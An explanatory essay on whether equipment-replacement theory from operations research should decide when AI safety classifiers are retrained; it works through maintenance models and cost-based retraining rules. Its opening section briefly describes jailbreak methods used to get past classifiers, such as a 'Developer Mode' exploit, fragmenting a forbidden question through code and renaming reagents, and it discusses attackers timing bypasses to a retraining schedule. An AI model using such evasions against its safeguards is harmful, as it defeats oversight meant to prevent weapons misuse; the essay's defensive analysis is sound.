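# Should equipment-replacement theory decide when AI safety classifiers are retrained?

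## The question and the five assumptions behind it

A safety classifier is a model that checks the prompts people send to an AI system, the system's answers, or both, and blocks or flags any it classifies as misuse. AI companies run classifiers alongside their main models because some dangerous requests succeed even when a model has been trained to refuse them. Classifiers miss more misuse as attackers change their methods, so companies retrain them and have to decide when. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things efficiently, has a well-developed theory of when to replace a machine that is wearing out, a decision that seems similar. Whether that theory should also decide when a company retrains a classifier depends on how closely the classifier resembles such a machine.

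### Scores, thresholds and jailbreaks

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that run during a conversation and stop the main model from responding when a request or answer looks harmful. If a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, a weaker model answers instead.

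A classifier turns each exchange into a score and compares it with a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The part that uses the least compute, a probe, takes numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. When the sum passes a threshold, a second classifier that needs more compute also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, into a final score. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal.

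Any such system makes two kinds of error. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmless requests and 20 attacks. With the threshold at 0.8, it stops 16 of the attacks and wrongly flags one harmless request. Its false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses, is 20%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might catch three more attacks and flag eleven more harmless requests, changing the rates to 5% and 1.2%. As long as some harmless requests score higher than some attacks, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

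In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The false negative rate is whatever results from that threshold. If attackers change their methods while the threshold stays the same, harmless users notice nothing and the extra errors are all missed attacks. A company can also choose to refuse more harmless requests in order to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, a buffer it calls a safety margin, so that a harmful request would have to look very innocent to get through.

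A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak into an exploit, the wording that fools the model, and a payload, the harmful question. A popular 2023 exploit told ChatGPT to act as a version of itself in "Developer Mode" and left a blank at the end for the user's question. Newer exploits also target the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question through computer code and had the model reassemble it, and others who got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answer.

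A jailbreak is universal if it works across most questions in a domain, and narrow if it unlocks one specific behaviour. A bypass here means any attack, universal or narrow, that the current version of a classifier fails to catch. Getting past a classifier often leaves the attacker with a less capable model. Under one fragmenting attack, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3%, while under another it fell only to 49%.

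No company has reduced successful attacks to zero. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These percentages describe each model's safeguards as a whole. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, fifty of them at 1.4% would give about an even chance of at least one success.

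Suppose a new jailbreak scores 0.3 in the example above. A threshold low enough to catch it would also block a large part of the harmless traffic, so it is more useful to retrain the classifier on examples of the new attack until such prompts score high. Companies can do this fairly often because the classifier is separate from the main model. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, which leaves its built-in refusals months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

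Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one retraining. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what it should allow and block, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In the company's testing, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and it retrained the classifier to change what was blocked, not to repair a decline in performance. Replacement theory is useful only when a company retrains a classifier because it has got worse at its job.

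### What starts a retraining

A retraining trigger is a rule for when to retrain a model. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, lists five for ordinary predictive models: a manual decision, a schedule, the arrival of new data, a drop in performance, and a marked change in the data. It mentions cost only in its advice on how often to schedule retraining. For safety classifiers, it is more useful to sort triggers by the information that sets them off.

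A calendar trigger starts retraining based only on the date. Piet and colleagues, for example, retrained a jailbreak detector every week on chatbot conversations from 2023, regardless of what had happened that week.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a classifier receives, whether or not anyone intends it. A drift alarm fires on a statistical change in either those inputs or the errors that result. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested an alarm called ADWIN, which splits a window of recent errors into an older and a newer part and fires when the average error in the two parts differs by more than chance would explain. Dasari gives the example of a fraud detector whose error rate rises five percent in an afternoon, a week before its next scheduled retraining. A team that follows the schedule would wait the week, while a team that uses an alarm might retrain that evening and then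 find that the rise was temporary.

The third kind of trigger is a reported bypass, in which someone shows the company an attack that works. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way of prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government, having learned of their report, put export controls on the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic describes the bypass as a borderline case involving routine defensive work, while CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that its severity "remains contested". Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted, so its age would not have helped a maintenance planner predict the need for retraining.

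A company using a computed cost threshold retrains when the expected loss from keeping the old model exceeds the cost of a new one. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents an algorithm that makes this decision from the data, the model and the queries it receives. For example, an online shop might know that retraining its recommendation model costs $400. It keeps the old model if it expects the model's extra mistakes to lose $150 in sales before the next review, but retrains if it expects them to lose $600. For a safety classifier, the corresponding quantity is the staleness loss, the extra harm per unit of time from using an old classifier instead of a freshly retrained one.

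Computed thresholds are still the exception. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that most methods rely on fixed schedules, threshold rules or other static logic. Retraining also takes time, whatever triggers it. In Dasari's model, the old version keeps working until the new one is trained and installed. The company therefore loses no service, whereas a factory that changes a pump may lose a day's production, but the company has to run a stale classifier in the meantime.

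### The proposal

Of the four triggers, replacement theory fits the computed cost threshold most naturally. The argument for using it is that replacement theory finds the cheapest time to renew a deteriorating asset, and a safety classifier is a deteriorating asset, so the theory should set the classifier's retraining trigger.

The idea deserves serious consideration because retraining a classifier involves the same trade-off as replacing an ageing factory pump. Retraining too often wastes computing, staff time and testing, while retraining too rarely lets attacks through. Replacement timing is an established field, and the works cited in *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025), a paper on predictive maintenance, cover warranties, spare parts, inspections and systems whose wear is monitored by sensors. Researchers have also begun to treat models in general this way. *When to retrain a machine learning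 model* (2025) aims to minimise the combined cost of retraining and mistakes over a chosen period. *The Challenger* (2025) treats the decision of when a firm should switch models as an optimisation problem that combines data costs, retraining costs and future gains. Both papers are aimed at business and industrial prediction.

The proposal assumes that a company has already decided to use a classifier and knows how to train it, and concerns only when to retrain it. How to retrain involves separate choices, such as whether people or the classifier itself should label the new examples, or whether one classifier should read both sides of a conversation. Whether to use classifiers at all is also a separate question. Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to the computing required and 0.38% to refusals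 of harmless queries. A company could decide either way based on those figures. When and how to retrain are not entirely separate, though. With the simple model Dasari studied, letting it learn from each new example between full retrainings mattered more than any choice of trigger.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "deteriorating asset". Classifiers get worse, and so do pumps, but the theory relies on more than that. Carrying it over from pumps to classifiers takes five assumptions:

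1. **Known law of deterioration.** The company knows how performance falls with time since the last retraining, at least as a set of probabilities. Without such a curve there is nothing to compute an interval from.
2. **Visible condition.** The company can see how well the classifier is working soon enough to act on it. Where it cannot, it must at least be able to find out by inspecting.
3. **Restoration by retraining.** A retrained classifier is as good as new, or better than the old one by a predictable amount. It does not lose old abilities while it gains new ones.
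4. **Priced losses.** The company can put the harm from missed attacks on the same scale as the cost of retraining, which in practice means money.
5. **Deterioration that does not react to the schedule.** The classifier would decay in the same way whatever rule the company used to time its retraining.

These assumptions can fail separately, and some failures are easier to handle than others. An engineer who cannot see a machine's condition can use its age instead, and can allow for imperfect repairs in the calculation. It is much less clear what to do when the decay depends on the schedule, because engineers using the theory take the decay as given and choose the schedule to suit it.

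A bearing wears at a rate set by load, speed and lubrication, and an engineer who moves its replacement from March to May does not change that rate. Random drift in a classifier's inputs is similar. Users pick up new slang and hobbies, and students come back in September, regardless of when the company last retrained its classifier. Adversarial deterioration, by contrast, is loss of accuracy caused by people who search for what the classifier misses and react to its updates. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as normal in security, where adversaries typically develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work.

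Telling the two apart takes some care, because a record of real attacks is not always a record of adversarial deterioration. Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who either does not know about their detector or does not tailor prompts to beat it. That assumption is right for their data, because the people who wrote those jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to fool chatbots and could not have been reacting to a detector that researchers built later.

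When a company's classifier is in public use, attackers can adapt to its retraining schedule. Suppose the company retrains on the first of every month, and attackers notice. Someone who finds a bypass on the 28th can use it at once and perhaps lose it three days later, or wait until the 2nd and have most of a month to use it. If enough attackers wait, the company's heaviest losses will come just after each retraining, and a planner who attributed those losses to wear would conclude that retraining caused them.

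## When replacing a worn machine pays and when waiting does

Factory pumps wear out, but they have no attackers waiting for their replacements to arrive. A pump that breaks during a shift costs its owner more than one replaced at a planned, quiet time. Replacing pumps early prevents some breakdowns but wastes some of their working life. Engineers use replacement theory to weigh these costs, and in several common cases it is better to leave the pump alone.

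### Replacing at a fixed age

Age replacement means replacing an item when it fails or when it reaches a fixed age T, whichever comes first. In *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, Barlow and Hunter (1960) worked out the best policies using renewal theory, the mathematics of processes that repeatedly start over.

Suppose a planned replacement costs c_p and a replacement after a failure costs c_f, which is larger because it includes the damage and the lost production. Let R(t) be the chance that a new machine is still working at age t, and F(t) = 1 − R(t) the chance that it has failed by then. A cycle runs from the installation of one machine to the installation of the next. It ends in a planned replacement with probability R(T) and in a failure with probability F(T), so its average cost is c_p R(T) + c_f F(T). Its average length, M(T), is the area under the curve R between 0 and T.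 Over many cycles the cost per month settles at

C(T) = [c_p R(T) + c_f F(T)] / M(T), where M(T) = ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt.

This is a ratio of two averages. According to *Leaf It to Renewal*, some papers on maintenance instead average the machines' individual cost rates, which gives a different number. If one machine costs 1 and lasts six months, and the next costs 5 and lasts one month, the owner has paid 6 over seven months, or 0.86 a month. Averaging the two machines' rates gives 2.58 a month.

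To find the cheapest age, differentiate C(T) and set the result to zero. After some rearranging, this leaves

h(T) M(T) − F(T) = c_p / (c_f − c_p),

where h is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a working machine fails now, given that it has survived so far. Nakagawa and Zhao (2013), in *Comparisons of Replacement Policies with Constant and Random Times*, also give the cost per month at the best age T*, which is (c_f − c_p) h(T*). That expression is the chance that the machine fails now, multiplied by what a failure adds to the bill, so it measures what the owner risks per month by leaving an old machine in place. The owner should keep the machine while that risk is below the average monthly cost of the whole policy, and replace it when the two are equal. This comparison, the marginal rule, turns up again in the other problems below.

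Suppose a machine's lifetime follows a Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes, with shape 2 and scale 12 months. Then R(t) = exp(−(t/12)²), and the hazard is t/72 per month, which rises linearly from zero to about 8% a month at six months. The average life is 10.6 months. With c_p = 1 and c_f = 5, the right-hand side of the equation is 1/4, and the solution is about 6.1 months.

| Replacement age | Share of machines that fail first | Cost per month |
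|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 0.42 |
| 4 months | 11% | 0.37 |
| 6.1 months | 23% | 0.34 |
| 9 months | 43% | 0.36 |
| 12 months | 63% | 0.39 |
| Only at failure | 100% | 0.47 |

The best policy costs 28% less than running every machine until it breaks, even though nearly a quarter of the machines still break. Missing the best replacement age by a few months matters much less. An owner who waits until nine months pays 6% more than the minimum. Replacing at twelve months adds about 16% and replacing at three adds 24%, so in this example being late costs less than being early by the same factor.

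Barlow and Hunter looked for the policy that keeps a machine running for the largest fraction of the time, without counting money. If c_p and c_f stand for hours of stoppage, the formula gives hours stopped per hour worked, and the age that minimises this ratio also maximises the running fraction. So the two kinds of replacement need a common scale, but it doesn't have to be money.

*Leaf It to Renewal* lists the calculation's other requirements. Failures must be evident as soon as they happen (hidden ones need a separate theory of inspection), a replacement must take no time and leave the machine as good as new, and lifetimes must be independent draws from the same distribution.

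Nakagawa and Zhao also studied replacement at random times, which can suit a computer or a machine that nobody wants to interrupt mid-job. If a random replacement costs the same as a planned one, no random schedule does better than the best fixed age, because a random schedule spreads replacements over ages that are no better. In their examples of age replacement, the two policies broke even when a random replacement cost between 40% and 65% as much as a planned one. The argument depends on lifetimes being the same whether or not the replacement date is predictable.

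### When waiting is cheaper

Some machines fail at a constant hazard, meaning a ten-year-old one is no more likely to break this month than a new one. A fuse that blows only when lightning strikes the line comes close. For a constant hazard, h(T) M(T) equals F(T) at every age, so the left-hand side of the equation is always zero and never reaches the positive number on the right. The cost per month keeps falling the longer the owner waits, because a planned replacement would buy a new fuse that is just as likely to blow as the old one. Drent, Drent and van Houtum note in *Optimal data pooling for shared learning in maintenance operations* (2023) that maintenance companies typically replace parts that have constant failure rates only after they fail.

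When the hazard falls as a machine ages, planned replacement makes failure more likely. Some machines leave the factory with a defect that shows up in the first few weeks. A machine that has run for a year probably has no such defect, and replacing it with a new one brings the early risk back.

Fox (1966), in *Adaptive Age Replacement*, a RAND Corporation memorandum written for NASA's Apollo programme, gives the usual rule of thumb: age replacement makes sense when failures cost more than planned replacements and the hazard strictly increases. For an owner who wants the lowest long-run cost per month, that is slightly too generous, because a hazard can go on rising and still level off too low. As T grows, the left-hand side of the equation climbs towards μh(∞) − 1, where μ is the average life and h(∞) is the level the hazard approaches. It reaches the right-hand side only if

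h(∞) > c_f / [μ(c_f − c_p)].

If a machine lasts ten months on average and a failure costs five times as much as a planned replacement, planned replacement pays only if the hazard eventually rises above 12.5% a month. That is a quarter higher than the 10% a month for a machine with the same average life and a constant hazard. If a failure costs only twice as much as a planned replacement, the hazard must eventually rise above 20% a month.

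Nakagawa and Zhao give an ordinary example, a part that survives one shock and fails at the second, with shocks arriving at random. Its hazard is zero when new and rises toward the rate at which shocks arrive, because an old part has almost certainly taken its first shock. Although the part wears, planned replacement pays only if a failure costs more than twice as much as a planned replacement.

Uncertainty about the wear can have a similar effect. Fox considered an owner who knows the shape of the rising hazard curve but not how fast this type of machine wears. For any particular rate of wear, some finite replacement age is best, but an owner who must commit to one interval has to average over the possible rates. The averaged hazard first rises and then falls, because a machine that has lasted a long time is probably one that wears slowly. Fox showed that the chosen interval should never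 end at an age where this averaged hazard is falling. Depending on what the owner knows about the rate, the best interval can be infinite, even if it would be finite were the true rate known.

Very fast wear can also make replacement pointless. In Drent and colleagues' model, the owner reviews each part at regular intervals and replaces it if its wear has passed a limit. As evidence of rapid wear builds up, that limit typically falls at first, then rises until it meets the level at which the part fails. By that point a new part would probably not last until the next review either, so paying for it early gains nothing.

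Waiting can be cheaper when a better machine is coming soon. Suppose an old machine costs $2,000 a month more to run than a new one, a replacement costs $10,000, and a much better model, which the owner will want as soon as it appears, is due in three months. Replacing now saves $6,000 in running costs over those months but means paying $10,000 twice, so waiting is $4,000 cheaper. If the better model were more than five months away, replacing now would be cheaper. Manufacturers are often late, so the wait could turn out to be that long.

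Drent, Kapodistria and Resing (2019), in *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*, solved a related problem for wind turbines. Engineers visit a wind park on fixed dates, perhaps every six months. They also come when a turbine breaks down, and can then service its neighbours at a somewhat higher price than on a planned visit. The best rule is to service a worn neighbour during the unplanned visit if the time until the next planned one exceeds a cut-off. Otherwise, the engineers should leave it and accept the small risk that it fails in the meantime.

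### Losses that grow gradually

Many machines get more expensive to run without ever breaking, so their owners have no failure to wait for. As scale builds up in a boiler, for example, the boiler burns more fuel each month for the same heat until somebody cleans it.

Suppose the loss at age t runs at a × t per month, and renewing the machine costs K. Over an interval of T months the losses add up to aT²/2. The average cost per month is therefore

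K/T + aT/2.

The renewal cost per month falls as the interval gets longer, while the average loss rises. Their sum is smallest at T* = √(2K/a), where it equals √(2Ka).

If cleaning the boiler costs $8,000 and the monthly cost of wasted fuel grows by $1,000 each month, the best interval between cleanings is √16, or four months. The owner then spends an average of $2,000 a month on cleaning and $2,000 a month on wasted fuel. Just before each cleaning, the boiler is wasting $4,000 of fuel a month, which equals the average monthly cost of cleaning and waste combined, as the marginal rule requires.

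Nakagawa and Zhao derive a more general formula for machines that mechanics patch up after each breakdown and replace at regular intervals. It reduces to this square root when the breakdown rate grows linearly. Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than the quantities it depends on. It only doubles if renewal becomes four times as expensive, and only halves if the loss grows four times as fast.

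If the owner uses r times the best interval, T*, the cost is the minimum multiplied by (r + 1/r)/2. An interval that is 20% too long adds less than 2% to the cost, one that is 50% too long adds 8%, and one that is twice as long as it should be adds 25%. Cleaning the boiler every eight months or every two months therefore costs $5,000 a month instead of $4,000. Because the formula for the best interval takes a square root, the owner would have to misjudge how fast the loss grows by a factor of four to choose either of those intervals.

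This is the theory's most encouraging result for anyone with poor data, but it assumes a loss that grows steadily. If the boiler runs perfectly for four months and tends to explode in the fifth, an owner who plans on five months instead of four gets the interval wrong by only 25% but can expect costs to rise by much more. The guarantee is also a percentage, and a 25% penalty on a minimum cost of $40 million a year is $10 million.

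A gradual loss can also level off. Under Nakagawa and Zhao's condition, replacing the machine at regular intervals then pays only if each renewal costs less than the total that a fresh machine, left to age, would ever save over a fully worn one. Suppose the boiler's waste climbs towards a ceiling of $2,000 a month, and a freshly cleaned boiler would waste $6,000 less in total during that climb than one already at the ceiling. If a cleaning costs $8,000, the owner should never clean it.

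### Replacing on measured condition

Age is only a proxy for wear, so an engineer who can measure wear directly may keep one pump and replace another installed on the same day.

Derman set out the basic model of machine replacement in 1963. It sorts wear into numbered states, from good to bad, and the machine moves between them as a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. At every inspection, the owner either keeps the machine or replaces it.

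In a simple example, a machine costs nothing extra to run when good, $300 a month when worn and $900 a month when bad. Each month it has an even chance of slipping one state, and a bad machine stays bad until the owner replaces it for $1,000. Replacing it as soon as it is worn gives an average of two good months for each $1,000, or $500 a month. Waiting until it is bad gives an average of two good months and two worn ones for $1,600, or $400 a month. Never replacing it costs $900 a month in the long run. The cheapest policy is to keep the machine while it is worn and replace it once it is bad.

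A control limit is a level of measured wear at or above which replacing is the cheaper action. It may seem obvious that the best policy always has this form, but it takes a theorem, and the theorem has conditions. Kolesar (1966), in *Minimum Cost Replacement Under Markovian Deterioration*, derived conditions of this kind and an efficient way to compute the limit. Ross, in *A Markovian Replacement Model with a Generalization to Include Stocking*, proved a more general version that needs three things:

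- The running cost must not fall as the state gets worse.
- The chance of failure in the next period must not fall either.
- Among machines that survive the period, one that starts in a worse state must be at least as likely to finish at or beyond any given level of wear.

The proof compares the expected future cost of replacing the machine with that of keeping it. The cost of replacing it is the same whatever state the machine is in, and the three conditions guarantee that the cost of keeping it never falls as that state gets worse. The cost of keeping the machine can therefore rise above the cost of replacing it only once, and the control limit is the state at which it does.

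The condition on future wear is the easiest to violate. Engineers sometimes drill a hole at the tip of a crack to stop it growing. A plate with a long crack that has stopped may be safer than one with a short crack that is still spreading. If the states are numbered by crack length, the best policy might be to replace the plate with the short crack and keep the other, which is impossible under a rule that replaces every plate whose crack exceeds a set length.

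When a machine can only get worse, Ross's result again gives the marginal rule. The owner should replace the machine exactly when its expected running cost in the next period, assuming it survives, exceeds the average cost per period of the best policy. In the three-state example that average is $400, so the owner should keep a machine with an expected running cost of $300 and replace it once that cost reaches $900.

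All of this assumes that the inspection reveals the true state. *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration* (Ross 1968, published as a journal article in 1971) drops that assumption. A production process is either good or bad, and the manager knows only the probability P that it is bad. In each period the manager can carry on producing, produce and pay for an inspection, or stop and overhaul the process. As P rises, the best choice can switch from inspecting back to carrying on without inspection before it becomes an overhaul. In Ross's example, the process has a 10% chance of going bad in each period, and the costs are 4 for producing in the bad state, 6 for an inspection and 10 for an overhaul. With eight periods to go, the best policy is to carry on while P is below 0.404, inspect up to 0.489, carry on again up to 0.521, and overhaul above that.

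The second stretch of carrying on occurs because the manager is going to overhaul the process in the next period anyway. An inspection would cost money without changing that plan, and it is slightly cheaper to get one more period of production before the overhaul. Specialists had missed this. Girshick and Rubin stated in 1952, for a similar problem, that a policy with three regions was always enough, and a counterexample appeared only in the 1960s.

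The mistake would hardly matter here, because at P = 0.505 Ross's formulas put the expected cost at about 19.15 for carrying on, 19.21 for inspecting and 19.22 for overhauling. *Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some researchers look for the best simple threshold even where a more complicated policy would be optimal, because complicated policies are hard to carry out.

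### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied the theory to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, where he had worked for more than twenty years. Zurcher gave Rust monthly mileage and repair records for 162 buses, covering roughly ten years. When a component failed on a bus with low mileage, it made sense to fix just that component. At high mileage, other components were likely to fail soon, and it could be cheaper to put in a rebuilt engine, which Zurcher considered at least as good as a new one.

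The records contain 124 engine replacements, at an average of about 216,000 miles and a little under six years. Mileage at replacement ranged widely, from about 83,000 to 387,000.

A textbook planner starts with the costs and how the machine wears, then calculates when to replace it. Rust worked backwards, starting with Zurcher's replacements and estimating the costs that would make them optimal. He had to because a bus that breaks down on its route loses passengers' goodwill as well as incurring the price of a tow, and nobody had recorded what that goodwill was worth. Rust's method can estimate such a cost from Zurcher's decisions, but only by assuming they were optimal. If Zurcher had been too cautious, the method would overestimate the cost of breakdowns.

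On average, Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles sooner than in the 1975 models, even though each replacement cost more ($9,499 versus $7,513). By the square-root rule, the higher cost should have made him wait about 12% longer. Rust's explanation was that running costs must have risen faster in the newer buses. Under the square-root rule, they would have had to rise about twice as fast per mile.

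Some of that gap arises because the averages include only engines that Zurcher had already replaced. Of the 48 newer GMC buses in the data, 21 had never had an engine replaced when the records ended. Those buses had run about 251,000 miles on average, well beyond the 200,000 at which he had replaced the others' engines. Leaving out engines that are still running makes wear look faster than it is, so Rust's full statistical model accounts for them. Anyone who estimates a lifetime from a short record has the same problem.

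The company also moved its older buses to charter work and quieter routes, where they covered fewer miles. Light use is a substitute for maintenance, so Rust acknowledged that a model in which the owner can only keep or replace an engine was "not strictly correct". He kept the simpler model because his sample was too small to separate the decision about how much to use a bus from the decision about when to replace its engine.

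Rust's calculations have held up well. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) corrected discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data, then repeated Rust's twelve main estimates. He also repeated six tests of whether Zurcher looked ahead or considered only immediate costs. The estimates changed modestly, and the test results barely changed.

### Estimating wear from data

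The classical results assume the law of wear is known, but owners usually have to estimate it. In the simplest case, they need very little data. If managers in Ross's two-state factory always inspect two months after an overhaul and find the process still good 81% of the time, its chance of staying good for one month is the square root of 0.81, or 90%, so it goes bad at a rate of 10% a month.

In Fox's approach, the owner improves the estimate with each replacement. They start with a range of beliefs about the rate of wear and update them whenever a machine fails or reaches its planned age. Fox's policy accounts for this learning when setting replacement intervals, and he proved that the intervals converge on the one the owner would choose if they knew the true rate. But replacing a machine early gives the owner less information about how long it would have lasted. Fox thought it intuitively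 right to err towards longer intervals while learning, though it was not clear by how much.

Recent work can use sensors that report wear while the machine is running, and no longer assumes that all parts of the same type wear alike. Moradi and colleagues study parts that each have their own hidden rate of wear and fail when the accumulated wear crosses a known level. An exact solution has to track every possible belief about every part, and quickly becomes too large to compute. In their simpler method, which in some cases needs only a spreadsheet, the owner estimates a part's rate of wear from its own sensor data, calculates the best safety margin below the failure level as if that estimate were exactly right, and replaces the part once its wear enters the margin.

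The benchmark for the policy is an imaginary owner who knows every part's true wear rate. The difference in average cost between the two shrinks to zero as parts last longer relative to the time between reviews, provided that the policy's estimates converge on the true rates. The policy also beat a leading Bayesian method on real wear data. The theoretical guarantee requires a part's wear in each period to be an independent draw from the same distribution, so that last month's sensor readings are a fair guide to next month's wear.

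Verleijsdonk, Drent and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* for networks of machines that share the cost of sending out an engineer. They trained replacement policies by trial and error in a simulation (reinforcement learning) and tested them on filament data from medical X-ray machines. Knowing the true wear rates would have reduced costs only modestly compared with estimating them along the way. The policies also worked when the researchers had to estimate from past records how much filaments vary.

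*Leaf It to Renewal* uses a different kind of information, a forecast of how long a part has left. At each review, its method compares replacing the part now with waiting until the next review. The forecast gives the chance of a failure before then, while the value of the extra time is calculated from the average cost over all parts of that type. Some earlier methods used the single part's forecast to calculate both, as if every future replacement would have the same life expectancy as the current part. The corrected method performed about as well as policies researchers had tuned on past failures, and it was less prone to error when there were few failures to learn from.

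The data are worth more when the owner knew less to begin with. Drent and colleagues compared owners who learn about each machine separately with owners who pool the records of several machines that wear at the same unknown rate. Pooling cut costs by almost 57% on average when the initial uncertainty about that rate was high, and by almost nothing when it was low. Only an owner with several such machines in service at once can get the large savings.

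## The cost comparison applied to a classifier under ordinary drift

A company with a single safety classifier can't learn from a fleet of similar machines, but it can study how the classifier's earlier versions deteriorated. Machine-learning researchers have based several retraining rules on such records. Their experiments test the first assumption, that deterioration follows a known law, under the most favorable conditions, because nobody in them reacts to the model.

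### Retraining rules that count the cost

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of a property firm whose model predicts house prices. If prices change for studio flats but the firm's customers ask only about mansions, the model becomes less accurate only on questions that customers don't ask. Their algorithm, CARA, estimates the staleness loss from recent examples that the model gets wrong, giving more weight to those that resemble customers' current questions. It then subtracts the same estimate for the model's training data, so that questions that were always hard do not trigger retraining. The owner has to state the retraining cost in the same units, for instance by deciding that five seconds of training count as much as 150 wrong answers.

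The simplest version of CARA retrains when the loss on the latest batch of data passes a threshold. A second version adds up the losses since the last retraining, and a third retrains at a fixed interval. All three use whichever threshold or interval would have been cheapest on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared them with the cheapest schedule possible in hindsight. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the threshold version cost 8% more than that schedule on Australian electricity prices and 6% more on flight delays. The drift alarm ADWIN cost 286% and 86% more, respectively. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained 20 times, compared with an average of 2.4 for CARA. Its accuracy was higher, at 72% against 68%, but not by enough to offset the cost of the extra retrainings.

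*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) proposes retraining when the expected loss from keeping the old model for one more period exceeds the retraining cost. This rule leads to retraining too late when losses grow gradually, because it leaves out the money a new model saves after its first period. The boiler in the previous section cost $8,000 to clean, and its monthly waste grew by $1,000 each month. An owner who compares one month's waste with the price of a cleaning waits eight months instead of four and pays 25% more. An owner who makes the comparison weekly, using one week's waste, waits almost three years, because a week's waste takes that long to reach $8,000.

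Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also tested the one-period rule. On artificial data that drifted gradually, it cost 185% more than the best schedule in hindsight, while CARA's threshold cost 46% more. The marginal rule explains the difference because it sets a lower bar, $4,000 a month instead of $8,000 for the boiler.

Regol and colleagues, in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the owner's total cost over T periods as

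C = cR + eN(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T),

where c is the cost of one retraining, R the number of retrainings, e the cost of one mistake, N the number of predictions per period, and p_t the error rate in period t of whichever model is then in use. This is the trade-off behind the square-root rule, without the requirement that losses grow in a straight line. Dividing by eN leaves a single number for the owner to set, α = c/(eN). If a retraining costs $500 and the model makes 1,000 predictions a period at $1 per mistake, α is 0.5, so one retraining costs as much as getting half of a period's predictions wrong.

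To minimise C, the owner needs the future error rates of models that do not exist yet. The method forecasts them from a record of how each past model performed on each later batch of data. In the experiments, seven earlier periods supplied 21 measurements. A simple linear regression predicts the error rate from when a model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs moved between the last two batches. The method puts a probability distribution around each forecast and works out the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the old model. It then picks the action with the lower 95th-percentile cost, which is a cautious rule because it compares bad outcomes. After each period, it adds the new measurements and fits the regression again.

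Regol and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and five real ones, including fake reviews and photographs of wild animals. Over a range of values of α, it had the lowest cost on every dataset except flight delays, where CARA's cost was slightly lower. On electricity prices with a high retraining cost (α = 0.9), its total cost was within 1% of that of the best schedule in hindsight. With a low retraining cost (α = 0.1), its total was 16% higher than that schedule's, and it retrained 2.5 times on average instead of the ideal 5.6. On video-game reviews with a low α, it retrained about as often as it should have, but at the wrong times.

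Misjudging α adds little to the owner's costs. Regol and colleagues checked this on one dataset, where α had to be far from its true value before the cost rose by more than 1%. Overestimating the cost of retraining raised the cost more than underestimating it did. Bad estimates also add little cost under the square-root rule.

They also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let L be the most that training one period later can change the error rate. Over eight periods, the owner should never retrain if α is above 49L. For example, if L is two percentage points, retraining is never worthwhile if it costs more than getting 98% of a period's predictions wrong. The limit is loose, though. On one of the artificial datasets, it ruled out retraining only above an α of 0.96, but retraining stopped being worthwhile at about 0.5.

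Some companies know what they can spend on retraining but not what a mistake costs them. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) lists an unknowable cost ratio as one of two cases in which a cost-based rule is less useful, the other being a model that updates almost continuously. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cost of a mistake with a budget. Its rule tracks a debt that rises with each update and falls by the budgeted amount every period. The model is updated only when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold that rises with the debt. If an update costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per period, each update adds 0.9 to the debt, which takes nine periods without an update to clear. Immediately after an update, the expected improvement must be more than three times as large as usual to justify a second one. The rule needs only a record of the model's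 past losses, and it beat four simpler policies on four datasets.

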